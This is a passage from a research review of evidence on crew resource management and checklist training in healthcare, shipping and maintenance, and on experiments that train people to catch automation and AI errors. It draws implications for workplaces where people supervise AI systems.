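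Neily and colleagues also found about 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations for every additional quarter a hospital spent in the programme, and fewer deaths where teams reported more briefings. An effective course would produce this pattern, but so would a rollout that started with the keenest hospitals. Nobody audited the teams' reports of briefings.

Some teams said they had learned in a briefing that a patient was taking a blood thinner, or that the right implant wasn't in the room. Threat and error management is meant to catch errors like these in time. But the study counted deaths, so it can't show whether staff broke fewer rules or made better decisions.

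### Why most hospital studies settle less

*Crew resource management training in healthcare* (Gross, Rusin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 61 courses that hospitals and medical schools had developed themselves. Nearly all the evaluations reported some benefit, but most evaluators had developed and taught the course they were judging. Several of the large multi-hospital studies that measured complications found no significant reduction, including one that trained about 1,300 people in maternity care.

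A French team led by Duclos came closest to a proper experiment, assigning whole groups of surgical staff at random. Major adverse events fell by about a third after the team training, but they fell by a similar amount in the control group. Without that comparison, the training would have appeared to be effective. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* (2022) also gives an imprecise estimate for deaths, compatible with anything from a 62 per cent reduction in the odds of dying to a 72 per cent increase.

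Nearly half of the course evaluations that Gross and colleagues reviewed explained none of the content in enough detail for an expert to reproduce it. Twenty-four courses covered decision making, but only three evaluations explained how the instructors taught it. About a third gave no specific qualifications for the trainers. Most of the courses lasted a day or less, while an airline's introductory course takes two or three days. A null result from such a course may therefore be weak evidence about CRM as airlines teach it.

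Pooled results show the training's effect on learning more clearly than its effect on safety. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* (Shoja, Ventura Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis in which O'Dea's team combined studies published up to 2013. Training had a substantial short-term effect on what staff knew and did, and a smaller one on their attitudes. O'Dea's team called for more research on patients' outcomes and on how long the effects last.

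More than a decade later, that research is still scarce. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026) found reliable improvements in learning and behaviour, but no study that had measured deaths or complications. Two of the studies it covers found that trained teams followed protocols more closely, and one of them also found fewer fixation errors, in which people cling to their first idea of what is wrong. The review rates the certainty of the evidence on clinical results as low or very low, because the studies were small and lacked control groups. The trained teams may also have followed protocols more closely because they forgot fewer steps, rather than because they stopped skipping them on purpose.

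Two evaluations from 2025 reported improvements among staff but did not measure adverse events. Schweikart, Melzer and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopy teams in *Crew resource management and threat and error management improve team communication*. *Transformation of Teamwork and Leadership into Obstetric Safety Culture* describes a Hong Kong programme that improved attitudes and behaviour, and leaves adverse events to a larger study.

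### The same checklist in two settings

Hospitals often adopt CRM and checklists together. *The surprising costs of on-site surgical team CRM training* (2025) mentions an intensive care programme that combined the two, after which complications and deaths fell, but this doesn't show which of them helped. Studies of checklists alone are useful here because a surgical checklist prompts staff to use some CRM habits without taking the course.

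The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient and the procedure, and say what might go wrong. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the checklist in eight cities around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009), and hospitals in many countries then adopted it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied the effects of its adoption across Ontario (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

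| | Eight hospitals (Haynes) | 101 hospitals in Ontario (Urbach) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82%, no significant change |
| Introduction | A local leader, management support, and feedback on the hospital's own weak points | Compulsory public reporting of compliance from July 2010 |
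| Evidence of use | Staff took all six measured safety steps for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Nearly all large community hospitals later reported 99% or 100% compliance |

Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted Ontario's compliance figures in an editorial, which The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises. The eight-city study gives a reason to share that doubt. Even with trained data collectors at every site and the backing of management, staff in that study missed at least one of six basic steps, such as giving antibiotics on time or counting the sponges, for 43 per cent of patients. In Ontario, someone at the hospital, often an operating-room nurse, recorded whether the team had completed the checklist. A nurse could honestly record it as complete even if the surgeon had mumbled through the items while everyone else kept working.

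Poor use doesn't fully explain the difference, though. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had used an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce the checklist. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably keener, did no better than those that adopted it late.

The eight-city study may overstate the benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew about the study. Most of the fall in deaths came from the poorer countries. At the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because about 61 per cent of them had outpatient surgery and a fifth had eye operations. Urbach and colleagues estimate that the change in the odds of dying was between a 20 per cent fall and a 3 per cent rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving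 of deaths.

Later research found mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016) reviewed 25 studies of the WHO checklist and reached the conclusion in its title. One American programme in the review added team training, monitoring and coaching, but even this did not improve every outcome. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 per cent, but deaths did not fall, and overall infections fell only from 3.13 to 2.96 per cent, which could be due to chance.

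The eight-city study is good evidence that a checklist can get staff to complete more of the required steps, at least while researchers are present. Ontario's experience is a warning against relying on reported compliance to measure this. A company that requires a person to approve every AI output can report 100 per cent compliance because the software won't proceed without a click. To find out whether anyone checked the output, the company would need to observe the reviewers or plant errors.

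### Ships and maintenance hangars

Shipping companies and navies call their version bridge resource management. Paul O'Connor, who also led the evaluation of the US Navy's aviators, found in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Bridge Resource Management Training* (2011) that the Navy's course for ships' officers had no significant effect on their knowledge or attitudes. The aviators had at least known the material and agreed with it, so the ships' course seems to have failed at an earlier stage. The course was adapted from aviation training, and Helmreich's group had already seen courses lose much of their effect when one airline borrowed them from another, which is a much smaller change than moving from a cockpit to a ship's bridge.

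Havinga, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *How Did Crew Resource Management Take-Off Outside of the Cockpit?*, reviewed CRM in shipping, nuclear power, oil and gas, and air traffic control. Nearly all the programmes aimed to improve safety and efficiency, but they differed in what they tried to change. Some worked on individuals' skills and others on the team or the wider organisation. Evaluators often measured something other than what the course was meant to change. For example, a course might aim to change how officers share work on the bridge, but its evaluators might hand out a questionnaire about stress, which would not show whether the officers shared work differently. Havinga and colleagues concluded that the studies do not establish a clear link between CRM and safety in these industries.

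Companies planning to teach "CRM for AI" could easily repeat this mistake by surveying how confident people feel about AI instead of testing how well they judge its answers.

Aircraft maintenance is closer to much AI-assisted work than flying is, because a mechanic's error may not show until long after the shift has ended. The best-known evaluation of CRM training in maintenance is a NASA report by Taylor and Robertson (1995). An American airline gave a CRM course to about 2,200 maintenance managers and other professional staff over two and a half years. Taylor and Robertson surveyed them before the course, immediately after it, and two, six and twelve months later.

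Three of the four measured attitudes improved immediately. The fourth, willingness to speak up, rose clearly above its starting level only after two months back at work, so an evaluation on the last day of the course would have missed the increase. The improvements were still there after a year. More positive attitudes also went with better performance on safety and dependability, but this is only a correlation, and records of that performance are an indirect measure of errors. They are an even weaker guide to whether mechanics followed procedures, and a survey of attitudes can't measure that either.

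### What the more successful programmes had in common

The VHA programme and the eight-city checklist study have the most encouraging results and share several features that the weaker efforts lacked. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so it is uncertain which mattered. They are still a better guide than the label "CRM", which covers everything from a one-hour lecture to a year of coaching.

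Both programmes started from local problems. Haynes and colleagues gave each site information about its own shortcomings before introducing the checklist, and the VHA's hospitals wrote versions for particular specialties. Training needs can also depend on how teams form. Marshall and Flanagan (2010), in *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, note that an emergency team may meet for the first time while the patient is already deteriorating. They would therefore train individuals to work in any team rather than train a fixed team together. They contrast this with aviation's stable crews, which is a little unfair because pilots may also have just met. But those pilots share the same procedures, while doctors and nurses usually train separately.

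Workplaces that use AI are well placed to study their own needs, because the software can record what it recommended and what the person did. Few are likely to then have someone independent establish which recommendations were wrong.

Realistic practice is supported more by its effect on behaviour than by proof that it saves lives. The VHA achieved its results with a day of lectures, discussion and videos, and added a mobile simulator only later, according to AHRQ. But staff did practise briefings on real operations after that day, and a coach called them about it. Haerkens, Jenkins and van der Hoeven (2012), in *Crew resource management in the ICU*, recommend simulator practice of mainly technical skills first, then the classroom course, then a second round of simulation focused on teamwork. They warn that simulation without the classroom course may focus too much on technical skills.

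For most AI-assisted work, realistic practice would be cheap. A pharmacist could practice at the usual screen, using old drafts with planted errors, and wouldn't need a mannequin. Airlines and many hospitals already have instructors who could run such a session. Law firms and other offices mostly don't, and tend to rely on a written policy or a short online module. At the law firm Butler Snow, two lawyers let invented citations through even though the firm had warned its lawyers about AI.

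Leadership is probably the condition that AI-assisted workplaces are least likely to meet. The VHA closed operating rooms for a day, which is expensive, and the eight-city study accepted only hospitals whose administrators supported it. South Carolina later offered its hospitals a twelve-part checklist programme, and *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* reports that each participating hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives. Such backing matters because some staff will resist. Haerkens and colleagues describe a surgical course that met considerable resistance, particularly from doctors, and in which debriefing and challenging authority were the hardest habits to establish. They want senior staff to set an example and to make CRM part of how they judge performance. (Haerkens, a surgeon and former air force pilot, founded an organisation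 that promotes such measures.)

A manager who bought an AI system to save time also has a reason to resist the training. It takes people away from their work, and the careful checking it teaches slows down every case. If the manager still expects the savings that justified the purchase, staff will learn to skip the checking.

The last condition is that the training must be repeated. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery* describes a surgical programme in which the death rate fell from 2.7 to 1 per cent nine months after the training, then rose to 1.5 per cent a year later. The programme had no comparison group and the changes may partly be due to chance, but military experience also suggests that the effects of training fade. The Dutch air force repeats its CRM course every three years because research found that knowledge and attitudes had declined by then.

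Three years between refreshers is far too long for people who supervise AI, since the system may change several times in that period. Outside aviation and a few other regulated industries, many employers have no regular refresher training to build on, but they could train staff whenever the software changes. When the supplier updates the model, for example, a hospital could give each pharmacist twenty practice drafts, some correct and some with the new version's typical mistakes, before anyone relies on it for a real patient.

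## Experiments on training people to catch AI errors

Practice drafts with planted errors are worth a pharmacist's time only if they make people better at catching errors. Psychologists began testing such training in the 1990s, using simple automated aids. They assigned participants to different training, so their results provide some evidence of its effects. The main recent studies use AI, or something participants believed was AI, but they don't compare trained people with otherwise similar untrained people.

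### Students in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes five experiments. In the first, 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched some gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced each event and told them which button to press.

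The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. They knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. They guessed that about 82 per cent of its directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so doubting the aid was evidently not enough to make them look at the gauges.

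Still, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Removing the aid would have lowered their overall accuracy, so it made sense to ask whether training could prevent the new errors and keep the benefit.

Skitka's second experiment tested that with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same screen while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Participants heard one of three sets of instructions, and half also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

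| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges and the map. | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive. | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely on aids too much, and make these two kinds of error. Check every directive. | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias cut errors of commission by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Neither ordering people to check nor the "Verify" prompt had a reliable effect. None of the instructions reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a directive from the aid gives people something to check, but to catch an omission they have to keep looking at the gauges when the aid is silent and nothing seems to be happening.

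Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that teams in the experiment were as likely as people working alone to miss events and to follow wrong directives. This suggests that adding a second approver may not be enough to reduce errors. The result is much weaker evidence about crews with CRM training, because both students were responsible for watching everything, neither was assigned a particular gauge, and the co-pilot had sums to do. The crew of United 173 had divided the fuel problem in much the same way. Automation bias also appeared in a companion study of real pilots that Kathleen Mosier, Skitka's collaborator at NASA, worked on. But all those pilots flew in pairs, so the study can't show whether a pair does better than one pilot.

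The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results support this if "prevented" means eliminated, because students who had learned about the bias still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. The review's conclusion does not mean that training has no effect.

In Skitka's second experiment, explaining automation bias to students raised the share of wrong directives they resisted from 36 to 57 per cent. The results cover only the twelve events where the aid failed, so they don't show whether these students also began to reject correct directives. By the checking formula, if an aid is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the gain disappears once people reject correct advice just 1.1 percentage points more often.

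### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Telling people that a system can fail is easy, but showing them may work better. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), using 24 engineering students in Berlin, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

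The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid, after the researchers told them all that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid caught all ten practice faults for half of the students and missed two for the other half. Students wrote down every fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how many they had found, so that anyone whose aid had failed would know it by the end of practice.

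The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Heard that the aid could fail | Heard it and saw it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The students who had only heard about failures caught up as soon as they experienced one. Missing a single fault apparently taught them to watch the system, which the warning had not done. In a hospital, that first missed fault might mean that a patient goes home without a blood thinner. Failure practice lets people have this experience before a real patient is involved.

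However, seeing the alarm fail did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. About 74 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the alarm fail did look around more while the aid was quiet (19 look-ups a minute instead of 14). An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Trainees who had seen the aid give false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

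People seem to learn to distrust particular functions of a system rather than the whole system. This is reasonable, but it makes training harder to design. If the only errors in a hospital's practice drafts are missing medicines, its pharmacists may get no better at spotting wrong doses.

Checking didn't always stop students from following the aid's wrong diagnosis either. Those who caught the error had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed the diagnosis. But a fifth of the students who followed it had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A course could address this by having people say, before they check, which reading would show that the advice is wrong, although Bahner and colleagues didn't test that.

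The experiment had only roughly a dozen students in each group, and they were tested right after the practice, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people had worked with a similar aid before it failed and whether they had already seen it fail. They too found that seeing failures had stronger effects than time spent with the aid. That is encouraging for failure practice, but an instructor who shows too many failures could discourage people from using a good system.

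### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Participants saw a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and had ten seconds, or seven in some rounds, to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

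Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those rounds include ones where the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that in rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for some differences between the groups.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. If that were right, whatever protected the cadets from bad advice would have made them neither more nor less likely to accept good advice.

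The figure is doubtful, though. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted rounds where the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 702 people playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, would have played roughly 1,580 rounds with AI advice, and they counted 1,592. They therefore seem to have included nearly every round with AI advice, even where the AI and the person agreed. A person who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then count as having rejected correct advice. So we don't really know how often either group rejected good advice that they needed.

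A bigger problem is that people were not assigned to West Point at random. Kahn and colleagues matched the groups on age and university education by taking only young, university-educated people from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, but the groups still differed in many other ways.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where they came from | One US academy | Nine countries |
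| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Average score for AI background, from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The practice rounds matter most here because, with two possible answers, 52 per cent is about what guessing would produce. People who are guessing have every reason to take advice, because they can't recognise the aircraft well enough to see that the advice is wrong. A gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, sex and age, but the adjustment didn't cover the year, the country or how hard people tried. Cadets who expect to use such systems in combat may have paid more attention than people answering a survey. The academy also selects its students, and only 45 per cent of invited cadets completed the experiment.

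Even if something about West Point did cause the difference, we can't tell from the comparison what it was, because cadets go through basic military training, study warfighting and learn about AI. Kahn and colleagues suspect that training and exposure to AI both helped, but they say they can't prove it. One of their results counts somewhat against the AI lessons, since people's AI background didn't predict whether they followed wrong advice once the model included which group they belonged to. A fairer test would teach the AI material to a random half of a year's cadets in the autumn and the rest in the spring, and test everyone in between.

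The study's best evidence of good judgement is that cadets took account of how well an adviser had reportedly been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). In this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it did not help the cadets. The same habit would be useful in a workplace that described its systems honestly.

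### Doctors who had taken an AI course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, found that doctors were still susceptible to bad AI advice after 20 hours of AI training. All 44 doctors had completed a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases.

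Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on a measure that covered their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave and the next steps they proposed. Doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with faulty advice.

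The average loss of 14 points across all six cases understates the effect of the faulty advice. If the three cases with sound advice were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the faulty advice was probably greater.

The trial can't show whether the course worked, because every doctor had taken it and the researchers randomised only the faulty advice. These doctors lost 14 points overall. If untrained doctors would have lost 28, the course halved the damage, but if they would also have lost 14, it achieved nothing. To distinguish these possibilities, a trial would need four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each receiving either sound or faulty advice. The groups with sound advice would also show whether the course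 made doctors reject correct recommendations, which this trial can't show.

A slightly earlier trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same limitation, since all 60 of its doctors had training in AI, including language models. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI (2026)* describes a US pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then did a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. Students could apply the lecture immediately, but this design can't separate the effect of the lecture from that of the exercise.

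A course that teaches only a little about AI could conceivably replace a beginner's wariness with misplaced confidence. Kahn and colleagues describe earlier research, by two of them, in which automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. That research compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it doesn't show that a course would have this effect, but it is a good reason to test people's decisions as well as their knowledge.

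Knowing the job seems to offer some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. A course on AI is unlikely to replace years of practice, and an employer who cuts back on job training may lose more than such a course can restore.

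### How close this comes to crew resource management

The table shows what each experiment examined. None of them gave people a full CRM course and then tested them with an AI system.

| Study | Who got the training | What it taught | Whether trained people rejected more correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Participants whom the researchers assigned to it | Facts about automation bias, and an instruction to check | Not reported |
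| Bahner and colleagues | Participants whom the researchers assigned to it | Practice with an alarm that sometimes failed | Not reported |
| Kahn and colleagues | Everyone at West Point | Military skills and some AI | About the same rate, on a doubtful measure |
| The 2025 physician trial | Every participant | Facts about language models, prompting and critical evaluation | No untrained group to compare |

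These experiments provide evidence about only a few parts of CRM, each taught alone. Participants learned to check an aid against the instruments, which is a monitoring skill, or practiced with failures, much as pilots do in a flight simulator. None learned to brief a colleague, divide up the work, state an intended action and wait for confirmation, or press a concern that somebody had ignored. Skitka's pairs were the only teams, and their training covered the aid rather than how to work together.

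These experiments don't measure violations either. Skitka's "must check" group came close, because a student who followed a directive without looking at the gauges disobeyed an instruction. But the experiment recorded which buttons students pressed and not where they looked, so its data can't show whether a student skipped the check or misread the gauge.

Bahner and colleagues used a better method, in which each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and vanished after ten seconds, so the computer recorded every check. Students looked up only about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to cross-check. Researchers could adapt this method slightly to measure violations by making the checks a written rule, adding time pressure, and asking people afterwards about each check they skipped. Some would have forgotten,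 and others would admit that they were in a hurry. People might not always answer honestly, but comparing skipped checks before and after a CRM course would still be more informative than another survey of attitudes.

The click records also help distinguish decision errors from other failures. The fifth of students who had all the evidence and still followed the wrong diagnosis made something close to a decision error. The others had not looked at enough evidence to decide properly. A course in weighing evidence might help the first group, but the others need to learn to examine more of the evidence before deciding.

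### Coordination or calibration

The experiments above don't compare coordination training with trust-calibration training, so they don't show which one to choose when trainers have only a day. Coordination training, like CRM, teaches a team to share tasks and pass on information. Trust-calibration training teaches people when a particular system is likely to be right, for example by having them work through cases and see the answers.

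In 2022 the National Academies listed the effect of training on trust in human-AI teams as a research gap. The committee wanted training to cover people's trust in one another as well as in the AI, and asked whether team members need to learn what an AI system is at all. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats team training and trust as separate strands of research, and still lists better trust calibration as a future task.

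The older experiments suggest that the effect of training may depend on the kind of error. Learning about automation bias helped Skitka's students resist wrong directives but not notice events that the aid had missed. Coordination training might help more with missed events. For example, the pilot could take the map and the joystick while the co-pilot paused the arithmetic every few seconds to read the gauges aloud. Calibration training would probably help more with wrong directives, since two people who both trust the aid can quickly agree on a mistake.

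Researchers could test this by giving some pairs one kind of training, some the other, some both and some neither. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Skitka found, they would need about 115 pairs in each group, or 460 in all. Recruiting that many pairs is feasible with students but very difficult with airline crews, which may be partly why so much of the argument about CRM and AI still rests on analogy.

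### What stronger models may change

All of these results predate the current generation of AI. The aids in Skitka's and Bahner's experiments gave short messages without reasons, and participants could check them against other information that was always accurate. Someone reviewing a language model's work may face a persuasive explanation and have no such information to check it against. The physician trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, and the researchers wrote the errors in its advice themselves. Doctors might find a newer model's own mistakes easier or harder to spot. The West Point experiment used scripted advice, so its results don't depend on any particular model, but members of the public took part in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

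Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who work with a very good model may therefore need failure practice more. The practice also carries a greater risk for them, because more of the advice they might learn to reject is correct. If the model is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, rejecting correct advice 0.2 percentage points more often would cancel out an improvement as large as the one Skitka found.

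Trainers face a dilemma about how many failures to show. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the aid missed two of the ten practice faults. A rate that high may leave trainees with too low an opinion of the system, but at a realistic rate of one in a hundred, most would finish a short session without seeing a failure. One solution is to use a high failure rate in practice, tell trainees that it is high, and finish with a run of ordinary cases in which the instructor counts how often trainees overrule correct answers.

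The Berlin results are also a reason to revise the practice cases with every AI update, because people who learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail may miss a new version's mistakes.

This training may not help people catch some errors. In the harder West Point rounds, one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out when they measured automation bias, because people couldn't confirm the answer themselves. This problem will become more common in real decisions as models take on work that their supervisors can't do.
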